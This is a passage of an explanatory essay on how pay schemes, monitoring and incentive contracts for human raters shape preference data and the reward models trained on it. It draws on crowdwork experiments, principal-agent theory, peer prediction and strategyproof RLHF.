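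| Average AI trainer | $31 | Mercor's compilation of data from job sites, from Dagens PS |
| Video editor | Up to $45 | Advertised by Mercor, from Mint |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Advertised, from PYMNTS |
| Poet | Up to $150 | Offered by Mercor, from Mint |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Advertised, from PYMNTS |
| Lawyer | $60–150 | Advertised by Mercor, from Dagens PS |
| Civil rights attorney | Up to $400 | Advertised, from PYMNTS |
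| Doctor | $110–250 | Advertised by Mercor, from Dagens PS |

Besides comparing answers, specialists in these jobs often write difficult problems and rubrics and correct the model's attempts, so their high rates don't show what a company pays for an ordinary preference label.

Figures for the pay workers receive are much scarcer than advertised rates, and they vary widely. An Italian lawyer and a doctor who work through Mercor described pay to Fast Company that roughly matches the advertisements. The lawyer's assignments start at about $80 an hour, and the doctor says the rate equals his medical pay. The Finnish broadcaster Yle found a company recruiting Swedish-speaking data labellers at €26 an hour or more, while workers on LinkedIn described rates as low as €3. Dagens PS, which relays both reports, also mentions a worker who says they lost $3,000 in unpaid earnings when a platform closed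 their account for cheating, which the worker denies. Rates can also fall during a project. Nolan repeats workers' accounts that pay for the same tasks dropped from $30 an hour to $16.

A high hourly rate doesn't guarantee a high income. Mercor claims to pay 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a New York Times story. That comes to about $930 a week each. Mercor also gives its average rate as $111 an hour, so if both figures are right, the average contractor works between eight and nine hours a week. Some presumably have other jobs and don't want more hours. Others may, like Victoria, have a good rate but no tasks.

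### Whether better pay buys better work

Early experiments on Mechanical Turk suggested that higher pay doesn't improve the quality of work. Mason and Watts found that people who earned more per task did more tasks but didn't do them any better. They attributed this to anchoring, meaning that workers used the rate offered to judge what the work was worth, so those who earned more also thought they deserved more and were no more motivated than those who earned less.

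Ho and colleagues got a different result in the proofreading task. They divided 1,000 workers into six groups, all with a base payment of 50 cents. Some workers could earn another dollar by finding at least 75% of the errors that other workers found. Among workers whose base payment wasn't guaranteed, those offered this bonus found 1.3 more errors on average than those offered no bonus. An unconditional extra dollar had the same effect, but the conditional bonus was cheaper because not everyone earned it. Workers offered the conditional bonus cost an average of 97 cents each, instead of $1.50.

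They think their results differ from earlier work because these workers didn't know how much work was enough. Someone who is unsure whether a buyer will accept her work has more reason to be careful when more money is at stake. In the earlier studies the tasks were easy, or the instructions may have made the required standard clear. Another of their experiments supports this explanation, because workers who needed to find "5 typos" for a bonus found 1.9 fewer than workers who needed "25%" of what others found, although the text had 20 errors and the two targets were nearly identical. Many raters of chatbot answers also have no clear standard to meet, so a pay rise might well make them more careful.

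The bonus had to be large to make a difference. Five cents had almost no effect, and across the sizes tested, each extra dollar led to about 1.4 more errors being found. The results also depended on the kind of task.

| Task | Workers | Did more time go with better work? | Effect of a possible $1 bonus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding spelling errors | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more errors a minute | 1.3 more errors found |
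| Spotting differences between images | 800 invited | Yes, 0.17 more correct answers a minute | More correct answers than under any other scheme |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No | No reliable effect |
| Transcribing accented speech | 400 | No | No reliable effect |

Workers already transcribed 95.2% of the handwriting correctly, so they had little room to improve. They transcribed only 75.4% of the speech correctly, but bonuses still didn't help, probably because they couldn't make out the remaining words however hard they listened. Ho and colleagues conclude that bonuses help only when extra effort can improve the result. They caution that the comparison between tasks is a correlation. Several of their effects also only just pass a one-sided significance test.

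Extra effort helps with some rating tasks more than others. The café rater can find the missing rent by reading more slowly, so a bonus might lead him to judge the critical answer's accuracy better. Extra effort is less likely to help him with a medical question beyond his knowledge, or to give him a preference where he has none. If so, better pay would most improve ratings of the parts of an answer that can be checked, and would improve ratings of tone or contested values less.

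Changes in pay may matter more than the level of pay. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, by Yin and others, found that the size of a bonus alone affected neither quality nor effort. But when workers did two tasks of the same type in a row, quality and effort rose if the second bonus was larger and fell if it was smaller. Ho and colleagues point out that even the smallest bonus was four times the base payment of one cent, and that the study had no group without a bonus, so it can't show whether bonuses work at all. The effect of a smaller second bonus is still suggestive, because workers whose rate drops from $30 to $16 for the same task are in a similar position, though they have far more at stake than a few cents.

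Workers also respond to what a bonus is for. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen social and financial incentive schemes on Mechanical Turk. Workers were most accurate when their pay depended on predicting other workers' answers. Most of the ordinary bonuses and penalties had little effect, perhaps because they were only three cents on a base of 30. The exception was a penalty for disagreeing with other workers. Both results come from questions that a crowd can answer correctly. If a vendor applied either scheme to a question such as whether an unhappy husband should leave his marriage, it would be paying raters to predict the majority's view rather than give their own.

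Clear instructions may improve raters' work more than extra pay does. In *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2023) asked 307 people to label whether the building entrances in 100 photographs were barrier-free for wheelchair users. One group had detailed rules, such as that a ramp must have a handrail, a second had an incomplete version of those rules, and a third had only the general standard that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Half of the participants could also earn a £3 bonus if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen labels were correct.

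Accuracy was 85.6% with rules, 76.8% with incomplete rules and 74.9% with the standard. The bonus made much less difference, with accuracy at 80.1% for people who had the chance of one and 78.2% for those who didn't. People with the chance of a bonus took 27% longer per image, so they seem to have tried harder, but the gain in accuracy was reliable only for those who also had the full rules. That group was the most accurate, though the paper reports its score as 86.7% in the main text and 87.5% in the abstract.

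The advantage of clear rules comes partly from the study's design. One of the researchers had decided the correct labels by applying the detailed rules, so participants who were given those rules knew the criteria for a correct answer. A participant who had only the general standard might sensibly call a gentle ramp without a handrail accessible and be marked wrong. The result is useful for a company that wants raters to apply its policy, but it doesn't show that rules make people better judges of access.

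It is also unclear how large the bonus was relative to base pay. Laux and colleagues told participants that the base rate was £4.50 an hour, but they also reported paying £4.50 for the whole task, which took less than five minutes on average. If they paid by the hour, base pay came to about 35 pence and the bonus was more than eight times as large. If they paid £4.50 for the task, participants earned about £58 an hour before any bonus, so the bonus may have mattered little to them.

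Some people do careful work without pay. *Towards Fair and Equitable Incentives to Motivate Paid and Unpaid Crowd Contributions* (Wallace, Massachi and colleagues, 2025) compared paid workers with unpaid visitors who edited a public database of computer science professors. The volunteers' edits were 1.9 times as accurate on facts that were hard to find and 1.5 times as accurate on data that required specialist knowledge. But the researchers didn't assign people to be paid or unpaid. The volunteers had chosen to come to the site, and many probably knew the field, so the comparison can't show that payment made anyone careless.

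Experiments that pay people in different ways to rate chatbot answers are harder to find. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) comes close. Its researchers recruited 90 people on Prolific, an online platform for research participants, to compare pairs of answers from a publicly available safety dataset. Workers got a base payment and could earn a 50% bonus for correctly answering golden questions, which are items with known answers mixed in with the rest. Raters who did well on carefully chosen golden questions tended to do well on the other items too, and the researchers suggest that such questions may encourage care. But they offered every worker the bonus, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the bonus from that of the questions.

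### Raters who hand the work to a chatbot

A rater can work faster by pasting both answers into a chatbot and copying its verdict. Per-task pay and time caps reward this directly. Hourly pay rewards it less, though copying still makes the work easier.

The first measurements of how often crowd workers use language models came from writing tasks. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize research abstracts and recorded their keystrokes to see whether they typed or pasted. They also used a classifier trained to recognize synthetic text, and estimated that 33–46% of the workers had used a language model.

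A follow-up the same year, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), estimated that around 30% of workers used a model when they had no instructions about it. Asking them not to use one and making it harder, for example by disabling copy and paste, cut that by about half. The summaries written with a model were good but resembled one another. Workers who were asked not to use a model wrote summaries with fewer of the keywords that carried essential information, so a buyer who looks only at quality might prefer workers who use a model despite being asked not to.

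More recent evidence suggests that the problem persists. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), a survey of researchers who collect data from people, still cites a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowdworkers use language models to produce text, and notes that the available countermeasures reduce this use but don't end it. Mercor also uses its time-tracking software to stop contractors from using AI to critique AI. Mint reports that a spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal some had been caught doing so, but the story doesn't say how many.

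None of these figures measures how often raters let a chatbot choose between two answers for them. The same methods would be hard to use for this, because a rater who copies a chatbot's choice only clicks a button and leaves no text for a classifier to examine. Screen monitoring can detect a chatbot open in another window, but not one on the rater's phone.

Raters who use chatbots could have a large effect on the training data even if most raters do their own work. Suppose that people who read the café answers are evenly divided, while a chatbot picks the encouraging one 90% of the time. If 30% of the ratings come from the chatbot, the encouraging answer wins 62% of the votes (0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 90%). The reward model would then score it about 0.5 higher, although the human raters had no preference on average. This bias is systematic, so buying more ratings from the same workforce wouldn't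 remove it. If raters used several models with different leanings, some of the bias might cancel out, but models trained on similar data may well have similar leanings.

Bonuses for accuracy offer limited protection against raters using a chatbot to do their work, since a good chatbot's answers will often be accurate enough to earn the bonus. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) describes how it becomes more and more expensive to keep people putting in effort with accuracy bonuses alone as AI suggestions become more accurate.

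Some companies now openly let raters use chatbots. Raters for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project that built reward models, could consult search engines and leading language models before choosing. This may help them catch factual errors, but it also means that their labels partly reflect the models' output, and a buyer who records those labels as human preferences cannot tell how much.

### Accuracy and preference

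Nearly all the experiments above measured accuracy on tasks with a right answer, such as whether a word is misspelled or whether two pictures are the same. Preference data usually have no right answer for each item, as Liu and colleagues point out, so researchers can't score the ratings in the same way. Even in the golden-question experiment, the answers counted as correct came from earlier human raters, so a rater who honestly disagreed with them would have looked careless.

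The experiments therefore support a limited version of the first premise, that pay and working conditions change the answers raters give. Money, instructions and the fear of rejection change how hard people work, and the extra effort improves accuracy on some tasks. It is reasonable to expect the same when raters check sums. But accuracy at finding spelling errors doesn't show whether a pay rise would make raters choose the critical café answer more often. To find out, researchers would need to give the same pairs of answers to raters on different pay schemes and compare which kinds of answer each group prefers.

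They could then train a reward model on each group's ratings to see whether the difference carries over to the model. No published study appears to have varied raters' pay and then trained a model on the results. *Skywork-Reward-V2* comes closest, but it varied the raters' information and tools. The same raters labelled three similar sets of pairs under different conditions, and the researchers used each set to improve an existing reward model. The model's score rose by 0.4 points when raters saw only the conversation and the two answers, by 1.1 points when they also had a language model's notes on what the task required, and by 3.2 points under the full procedure with search engines and chatbots. Changes in raters' working conditions can therefore affect the trained model. However, the scores measure overall performance, so they don't show whether a model has become more or less inclined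 to encourage people who want to open cafés.

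## Paying for care that the company cannot observe

Without such an experiment, predictions about how pay affects ratings have to come partly from economic theory. The company can see that the café rater chose the encouraging answer, but not whether he checked the sums first. Economists call this moral hazard, which arises when one party pays another for effort it can't observe.

Liu and colleagues analyse this problem as a game between a company and one rater, leaving out the vendor in between. The company offers a contract, and the rater then chooses η (eta), the fraction of pairs on which he actually weighs the answers. On the rest he picks at random. The company never sees η, so it checks n of his ratings and pays him according to how many pass.

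A guess passes half the time, so a rater who is careful on a share η of pairs passes each check with probability (1 + cη)/2, where c, between 0 and 1, measures how informative the check is. With a perfect check (c = 1), a rater who is careful on 80% of pairs passes 90% of the time, and the company can estimate this share by doubling the pass rate and subtracting 1.

### The rater's choice

The rater and the company want different things from the contract:

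$$U_{\text{rater}} = G(w) - E(\eta), \qquad U_{\text{company}} = \mu(\eta) - w$$

Here w is the rater's pay, G(w) is what the money is worth to him, E(η) is the burden of his effort, and μ(η) is the value of his ratings to the company.

Two constraints limit the contract. Under the participation constraint, the rater must expect to do at least as well as he would by turning the job down. Under the incentive constraint, he chooses the η that is best for him. If the company could observe η and write it into the contract, only the participation constraint would apply. Liu and colleagues measure the gap between that ideal outcome and the one the company can attain when both constraints apply.

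Suppose the rater gets a batch of 100 comparisons and his effort costs him kη²/2, with k = $100. Being careful on half the batch costs him the equivalent of $12.50, and being careful on all of it costs $50, because care gets harder as he tires. The company pays a base amount plus b dollars per unit of measured η. If the measurement is right on average, his expected payoff is

$$a + b\eta - \frac{k\eta^2}{2}$$

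where a is the base pay. A little more care earns him b and costs him kη, so he stops at η = b/k. At b = $40 he is careful on 40% of the pairs, and at b = $80 on 80%. With flat pay, b is zero and he guesses on every pair.

That last result assumes that he cares only about money and effort. If guessing throughout would trouble his conscience as much as losing $50, flat pay would give η = 0.5. The unpaid visitors who carefully edited a database of computer science professors show that people do have such motives.

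Now suppose that each unit of η is worth $80 to the company and that the rater could get $20 from another use of his time. The ideal is η = 0.8. His ratings are then worth $64, and he needs $52 (the $20 plus $32 for his effort), which leaves the company $12. If he is risk-neutral, meaning he cares only about his average pay, the company can get this result without observing η. It sets b at $80 and base pay at minus $12. He then chooses η = 0.8 himself and averages $52.

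Liu and colleagues show that for a risk-neutral rater the gap is zero no matter how few ratings the company checks. If the company checked only one, the rater's measured η would be either 1 or −1. He would receive $68 if the rating passed and owe the company $92 if it failed. Hardly anyone who lives on this income would accept that, so Liu and colleagues assume in their main results that raters are risk-averse.

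### A sliding scale or a bonus

Checking more ratings makes the rater's pay depend less on luck. With 100 checks, the measured careful share of a rater at η = 0.8 is typically off by about 0.06, which moves his pay by $4.80. A risk-averse rater wants compensation for this uncertainty, and the extra cost to the company is roughly proportional to the variance of his pay. When pay is linear in measured quality, as it is here, the variance is proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of checks, so four times as many checks cut the extra cost to roughly a quarter.

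Many companies use a simpler scheme, in which the rater gets a bonus if enough of his ratings pass a check. Suppose he needs 85 passes out of 100. If he is careful on every pair and the check is perfect, he is sure to get the bonus. He can therefore relax a little at almost no risk, and he keeps relaxing until the effort saved no longer makes up for the growing chance of missing the bonus. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* describes the rater as "shrinking" his effort. With more checks, the result depends less on luck, so he can safely aim closer to the pass mark.

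This drift is why a bonus closes the gap so slowly. Extra care affects the chance of passing most when the rater is near the mark. On a graph, the effect of extra care is a bell curve centred near the pass mark, and its peak rises in proportion to √n as the company checks more items. The rater settles on the upper slope of the curve, at the point where the benefit of extra care has fallen to its cost. If z is his distance above the mark in standard deviations, then

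$$\sqrt{n}\,e^{-z^2/2} \approx \text{constant}, \quad\text{so}\quad z \approx \sqrt{\log n} \quad\text{and}\quad P(\text{fail}) \approx \frac{e^{-z^2/2}}{z} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{n\log n}}$$

up to constant factors. The variance of his pay shrinks at the same rate as his chance of failing, and so does the gap.

The table compares linear pay with bonuses that lead the same rater to choose η = 0.8.

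| Ratings checked | Typical variation in linear pay | Bonus with the same effect | Chance he misses the bonus | Typical variation in bonus pay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | $4.80 | $52 for at least 85 passes | 4.0% | $10.20 |
| 400 | $2.40 | $44 for at least 348 passes | 2.2% | $6.40 |

Even with 100 checks, a rater who does exactly what the company wants loses his bonus about one time in 25.

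Liu and colleagues also prove that no contract closes the gap faster than 1/n. Frick and others had earlier found that bonuses close it exponentially fast, but they assumed that people choose from a few fixed levels of effort. If a rater could only be careful on 50% or 80% of pairs, the company could safely set the pass mark between the two, but a real rater can choose any level in between, such as 79%. Better checks also narrow the gap. In the example, a check half as informative (c = 0.5) would require about nine times as many checked ratings to reach the same gap.

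A drawback of linear pay is that it can require the company to fine raters. In the example, base pay was minus $12, so a rater who guessed throughout would owe the company money on average. If the company can't fine raters, the best linear contract pays about $63 per unit of η with no base pay. The rater is then careful on 63% of the pairs, and the company keeps $10.60 instead of $12. The bonus contract for 100 checks needs no fine, because its base pay is about $2 before any compensation for risk. The theorem on linear pay holds only if some linear contract within the allowed range of pay leads the rater to choose the ideal η. A bonus may be the better choice for raters with little money and small batches.

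### How real raters differ

Liu and colleagues tested their contracts in numerical simulations, with utility functions they chose themselves. The Prolific experiment with golden questions didn't compare contracts, so how far the theory applies to real raters depends on its assumptions.

Risk aversion is a safe assumption for people who may lose their only source of work at short notice, and it is reasonable to assume that care gets harder as people do more of it. But Liu and colleagues also assume that a rater is equally likely to be careful on every pair, even though the café pair takes six minutes to check and others take one. A rater who skimps will probably do so on the long pairs, where the better answer is hardest to recognize.

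To calculate the right contract, the company also has to know how burdensome the rater finds effort, and the rater has to know the contract. Many raters don't know the pass mark, so they can't lower their effort to just meet it. Ho and colleagues' proofreaders seem to have worked harder for that reason. The theory also covers only the current batch. A rater who is removed for failing loses everything he would have earned later, so the threat of removal works like a very large bonus and should keep him further above the pass mark.

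The most doubtful assumption is that careless raters choose at random. If 73% of careful raters prefer the encouraging café answer and everyone is careful on half the pairs, that answer wins 61.5% of the votes, so the preference looks weaker but doesn't change direction. The golden-questions paper also models raters whose errors fall mainly on close calls but still don't favour either answer. It multiplies the difference between the two answers' scores by a number between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the encouraging answer still wins about 62% of the votes, and an answer that 95% of careful raters prefer wins about 81%.

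Both papers support the first premise, that pay changes ratings, but they rule out the second by assuming that careless raters choose at random. If hurried raters choose the friendlier answer, their mistakes won't cancel out. Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent raters were more lenient about harm, which would count against the assumption of random choice if the study's measure of consistency were more reliable.

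A contract can even reward such a shortcut. One check that Liu and colleagues recommend is to show a rater the same pair twice and compare the two choices. A rater who always picks the friendlier answer will pass every time and collect the full bonus.

### Care that nobody measures

Liu and colleagues describe care with a single number, but raters have several things to be careful about. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) that when parts of a job compete for a worker's effort, paying for the part the employer can measure draws effort away from the others. If an unmeasured part is important enough, weak incentives or even flat pay may be best. In one of their examples, teachers paid according to pupils' test scores might neglect to teach creative thinking.

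Suppose a reviewer can easily tell whether a rater followed the guidelines on format and tone, but not whether he thought about the advice. The café rater cares about both parts of the job and would willingly spend two minutes on each. Every minute on one part makes the other more tiring. Let his effort cost, in cents,

$$10\left(\frac{r^2}{2} + \frac{s^2}{2} + \frac{rs}{2}\right)$$

where r is the time he spends on the rules and s the time on the substance of the advice, both in minutes. He also gets satisfaction worth 30 cents from each minute of either. If the company adds a bonus for following the rules, he divides his time like this:

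| Bonus per minute spent on the rules | Minutes on the rules | Minutes on the substance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 2 | 2 |
| 15 cents | 4 | 1 |
| 30 cents | 6 | 0 |

In the last row, the rater works two minutes longer than he did without a bonus and follows the rules more closely, but he never checks whether the café can pay its rent. Scoring raters on speed makes this worse. With a cap of four minutes per pair, the 15-cent bonus leaves him half a minute to check the substance. A manager who looked only at speed and compliance would conclude that both schemes had succeeded.

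This could push ratings in the same direction. Suppose the guidelines favour answers that give practical next steps. The encouraging café answer clearly gives them, while the critical answer's main strength is a calculation that takes minutes to check. Everyone on the project is scored the same way, so they all have the same reason to favour the encouraging answer. The company wrote the rules and may have intended part of this effect, but it probably didn't intend raters to ignore the budget.

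The prediction depends on the two parts of the job competing for effort. If a rater has to read an answer closely to apply the rules, he may also notice the missing rent, and paying for compliance would then improve both parts. Whether the two parts compete probably varies with the guidelines, and no published study seems to have measured this in preference data.

### Paying raters to agree

A company without an answer key might pay raters for agreeing with each other, which gives the raters a reason to guess what the majority thinks.

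Suppose a rater prefers the critical café answer but expects 73% of the others to choose the encouraging one. If she earns a dollar for matching a randomly chosen colleague, she can expect to earn an average of 27 cents by answering honestly and 73 cents by answering dishonestly. This gives raters a reason to hide minority views. They could also all earn the full dollar without reading anything if everyone clicked the left-hand answer.

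Peer prediction is a family of payment schemes that compare raters with each other but try to remove these incentives. In *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (2013), Dasgupta and Ghosh proposed one for questions with two possible answers. A rater earns a point for matching a colleague on a pair that both judged. The company then subtracts the rate at which the two raters would match by chance, which it estimates from their answers to pairs that only one of them saw. Two raters who always click left match on every shared pair, but their estimated chance rate is also 100%, so they earn nothing.

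Suppose the software puts the answers in random order and records each choice as left or right. Suppose also that two raters who weigh the answers agree on 80% of the pairs they both rate.

| What both raters do | Matches on shared pairs | Matches by chance | Average score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always click left | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Click at random | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Weigh the answers | 80% | 50% | 0.30 |
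| Pick the friendlier answer | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Careful work earns more than mindless clicking, as Dasgupta and Ghosh intended. They proved that honest effort by everyone is an equilibrium, meaning that no rater gains by changing strategy alone, and that no other equilibrium pays more. But they assumed that raters have only their own judgement of the right answer to go on. In the last row, raters earn more by judging on friendliness than by working honestly. Friendliness is easy to see, and the friendlier answer is sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, so the correction for chance doesn't remove the reward for agreeing on it. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown raised this kind of objection to peer prediction in 2016.

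Dasgupta and Ghosh also assumed that each question has a correct answer, which careful raters are more likely than not to find. A rater who values candour more than her colleagues do might match them on only 40% of shared pairs. She would then score −0.10 for careful, honest work and could do better by clicking at random. Liu and colleagues doubt that schemes that compare raters suit preference data, because people may legitimately disagree.

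### The Bayesian truth serum

The psychologist and economist Drazen Prelec designed a scheme for questions without a correct answer. In *A Bayesian Truth Serum for Subjective Data* (2004), he proposed asking people for their own answer and for the percentage of others who will give each answer. A person who chooses answer i then scores

$$\log\frac{\bar{x}_i}{\bar{y}_i} + \sum_j \bar{x}_j \log\frac{y_j}{\bar{x}_j}$$

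Here $\bar{x}_j$ is the share of people who chose answer j, $\bar{y}_j$ is the geometric mean of the shares people predicted, and $y_j$ is this person's prediction. The first term rewards answers that are more common than people predicted, and the second rewards accurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of raters choose the critical café answer and 60% choose the encouraging one, but raters predicted, on average, a split of 25% to 75%. A rater who chose the critical answer gets log(0.40/0.25) = 0.47 for her choice. If she also predicted 25% and 75%, she loses 0.05 for the error, so her total is 0.42. A rater who made the same prediction but chose the encouraging answer gets −0.22 for his choice and −0.28 in total. The minority answer scores higher here because raters underestimated how many would choose it.

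A rater can't know the result in advance, but if she prefers the critical answer, that is some evidence that other people do too. She should therefore expect it to be more common than the average person predicts, so her best choice is to report her own preference. Prelec proved that honesty is an equilibrium if there are enough respondents, they begin with the same beliefs about the population, and people with the same taste draw the same conclusions from it.

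Those conditions are hard to meet in commercial rating. The scheme needs many people to judge each pair, but companies often collect only one label. Raters have to make a prediction as well as a choice, which takes time. They also have to trust that honest answers earn more, since few will work through the logarithms. And rewarding honesty doesn't help when a rater has no preference between the two answers.

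### Raters who want to steer the model

The raters discussed so far want money and easier work. Some raters might instead want to change the model. A rater who thinks chatbots are too soft on people could exaggerate her preference for blunt answers to push the model further in that direction.

A reward model's ranking of answers can depend on how often each answer wins across all comparisons. This resembles a Borda count, an election in which candidates earn points for every rival they are ranked above. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), a survey of research on learned voting rules, notes that this can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. Suppose five raters compare an encouraging answer, a critical one and a rambling one. All five think the rambling answer is worst, but three prefer the encouraging answer to the critical one and two prefer the reverse.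 If all five report honestly, the encouraging answer wins 80% of its comparisons and the critical answer wins 70%. If the two who prefer the critical answer falsely say that the rambling answer beats the encouraging one, the encouraging answer's share falls to 60% and the critical answer ranks first.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, proposed to control such raters by changing how much weight each one gets. In their scheme, a rater reports the probability that one answer is better. The company later learns which answer customers preferred, then reduces each rater's weight in proportion to the squared error of the report. If a rater believes the probability is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives her an expected squared error of 0.21, while exaggerating to 1 gives 0.30. With five raters and 100 rounds of about the same difficulty, the formula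 would leave an honest rater with roughly three times the weight of one who exaggerates this much.

They prove that honesty is best for raters who want as much weight as possible over time. They also prove that the company's average loss, compared with relying on the most accurate rater from the start, shrinks towards zero. A plain average doesn't achieve this because it always gives every rater equal weight. But their simulation used randomly generated preferences and correct answers, so it is weak evidence of how people would respond.

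The larger difficulty is that the company has to find out later who was right. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, apply the idea to questions such as whether a road was congested, which a company can check against sensors in the pavement. They say that ordinary tasks on Mechanical Turk can't be verified this way. Neither can the advice about the café, unless the company waits to see whether the business fails.

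If no such check exists, a company can try to combine ratings so that raters gain nothing by lying. A method is strategyproof if no rater can get a model she likes better by misreporting, whatever the others do. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that existing methods for combining diverse preferences are not strategyproof, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can almost completely ruin the result. In their example, a rater exaggerates a preference about something that matters to nobody. Suppose every critical answer has bullet points and no encouraging answer does. A rater who wants more criticism could pretend to care enormously about bullet points, and no one else's ratings would offset hers.

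Removing every incentive for raters to misreport their preferences can make the model much worse. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with k raters, any strategyproof method, meaning one under which no rater gains by lying, can produce a model that gives raters only 1/k of the average satisfaction they would get from the best possible model. With ten raters, that is a tenth. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which says roughly that a voting rule that never rewards lying must either follow one fixed voter or choose between two fixed options. A model that follows one rater's preferences does badly when all the others want the opposite. This is a worst case, and raters who mostly agree would lose much less.

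A false vote on one pair of answers can help a rater elsewhere, because a reward model uses votes on many pairs to score answers that nobody has rated. The theorem can therefore hold even though a simple majority vote between two answers gives nobody a reason to lie. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a reward model fitted to several raters is itself a voting rule, and that taking a majority vote on each comparison doesn't make it strategyproof. It recommends that designers state which desirable property their method gives up.

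Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise that estimates each rater's scoring function separately, takes the median for each feature of an answer, and chooses cautiously where the estimates are uncertain. Suppose five raters want bluntness levels of 2, 4, 5, 6 and 9. If the rater who wants 9 claims to want 20, the average rises from 5.2 to 7.4, but the median stays at 5. The method is only approximately strategyproof, though raters have less to gain from lying as each supplies more labels.

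It needs two strong assumptions: that each rater's preferences are a weighted sum of known features, and that the company can set each feature of the model's answers independently. The second assumption defeats the bullet-point trick, because a rater who lied would get bullet points but no extra criticism. In practice, features are harder to separate. For example, it is hard to make an answer more candid about a failing budget without also making it less encouraging.

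The method also needs a lot of data from each person. One part of its error grows with the number of raters and shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels each provides. If the number of raters doubles, each must provide about four times as many labels to keep that part constant, which makes about eight times as many in total. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) treats strategyproofness as one of several goals for alignment, alongside total welfare and limits on harm.

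Other researchers propose paying raters so that honesty is their best strategy. Hao and Duan consider such payments hard to use in practice, as do Kleine Buening and colleagues, but this objection is less convincing when the raters are already on a payroll.

None of these papers shows that paid raters try to steer models. A rater who supplies a few hundred labels among many thousands has little influence and seldom knows how the company combines the labels. An organized group, or users who rate a chatbot because they care about its politics, would have more reason to try. Hao and Duan do cite evidence that paid workers misreport for money. A substantial number of Mechanical Turk workers gave false answers to screening questions, for example about their experience or the devices they owned, to get into better-paid tasks.

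## Which rater errors a model learns

When a tired rater stops reading, how he chooses determines whether his errors are random and average out or form a systematic bias that remains in the data.

### Coin flips and shortcuts

Let p be the probability that a careful rater prefers the encouraging café answer, and let η again be the share of pairs on which raters are careful. Liu and colleagues assume that raters flip a coin on the rest. The encouraging answer then wins with probability

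$$q = \eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad q - \frac{1}{2} = \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)$$

The second equation shows that coin flips bring the vote closer to an even split but never carry it to the other side.

Now suppose that careless raters pick whichever answer is longer, and the encouraging answer is longer. It gets every careless vote, so

$$q = \eta p + (1-\eta)$$

Suppose 40% of raters prefer the encouraging answer when they judge carefully, and every rater judges carefully on 70% of pairs. If raters choose at random on the other 30%, the encouraging answer gets 43% of the votes and still loses, but if they always choose the encouraging answer on those pairs, it wins with 58%.

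The verdict flips when ηp + (1 − η) exceeds one half, or equivalently when η is below 1/(2(1 − p)). For p = 0.4, this threshold is about 0.83.

| Careful raters who prefer the encouraging answer | It wins if raters are careful on fewer than |
| --- | --- |
| 49% | 98% of pairs |
| 40% | 83% |
| 25% | 67% |
| 10% | 56% |
| None | 50% |

Rater errors are most likely to flip the preference a model learns when the two answers are close. In the earlier contract example, the company's best contract had the rater judge 80% of his pairs carefully, on the assumption that he rated the rest at random. If he used the shortcut on the rest instead, the encouraging answer would win with 52% of his ratings. A company that wrongly assumes its raters' errors are random will therefore pay for too little care.

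Real raters probably mix the two habits, and some may use shortcuts that point the other way. With p = 0.4 and η = 0.7, the verdict flips if about 47% of the careless ratings follow the shortcut and the rest are coin flips.

Buying more ratings fixes only the coin flips. This table gives the approximate chance that a majority picks the encouraging answer, against the preference of most careful raters:

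| Ratings of the pair | All careful | Coin flips on 30% | Shortcut on 30% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 25 | 15% | 24% | 79% |
| 101 | 2% | 8% | 95% |
| 1,001 | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | Almost 100% |

The same thing can happen across a whole dataset of single ratings, because the reward model learns from similar pairs together.

Engineers can also try to correct the labels mathematically. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes Robust DPO, a version of direct preference optimization that subtracts the effect of labels flipped at a known rate ε. On average, it replaces the recorded share q with

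$$\frac{q-\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

A coin flip contradicts the rater's careful choice half the time, so coin flips on 30% of pairs amount to ε = 0.15. The formula turns the recorded 43% back into the true 40%. But the same correction turns the shortcut data's 58% into 61%, which is further from the truth. To undo the shortcut, an engineer would have to know which answers it favours and how often raters use it.

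### How training enlarges a small lead

A vote of 58% to 42% is a narrow win. Whether it stays narrow in the model's behaviour depends on the penalty β.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the optimum of the training objective by setting its derivative to zero for each answer. The ideal model gives an answer its original probability multiplied by exp(r/β), up to a constant that is the same for every answer. For any two answers A and B, the constant cancels:

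$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times \exp\left(\frac{r_A - r_B}{\beta}\right)$$

If the reward model fits the votes exactly, the Bradley-Terry formula makes exp(r_A − r_B) equal to q/(1 − q). Training therefore multiplies A's odds by

$$\left(\frac{q}{1-q}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

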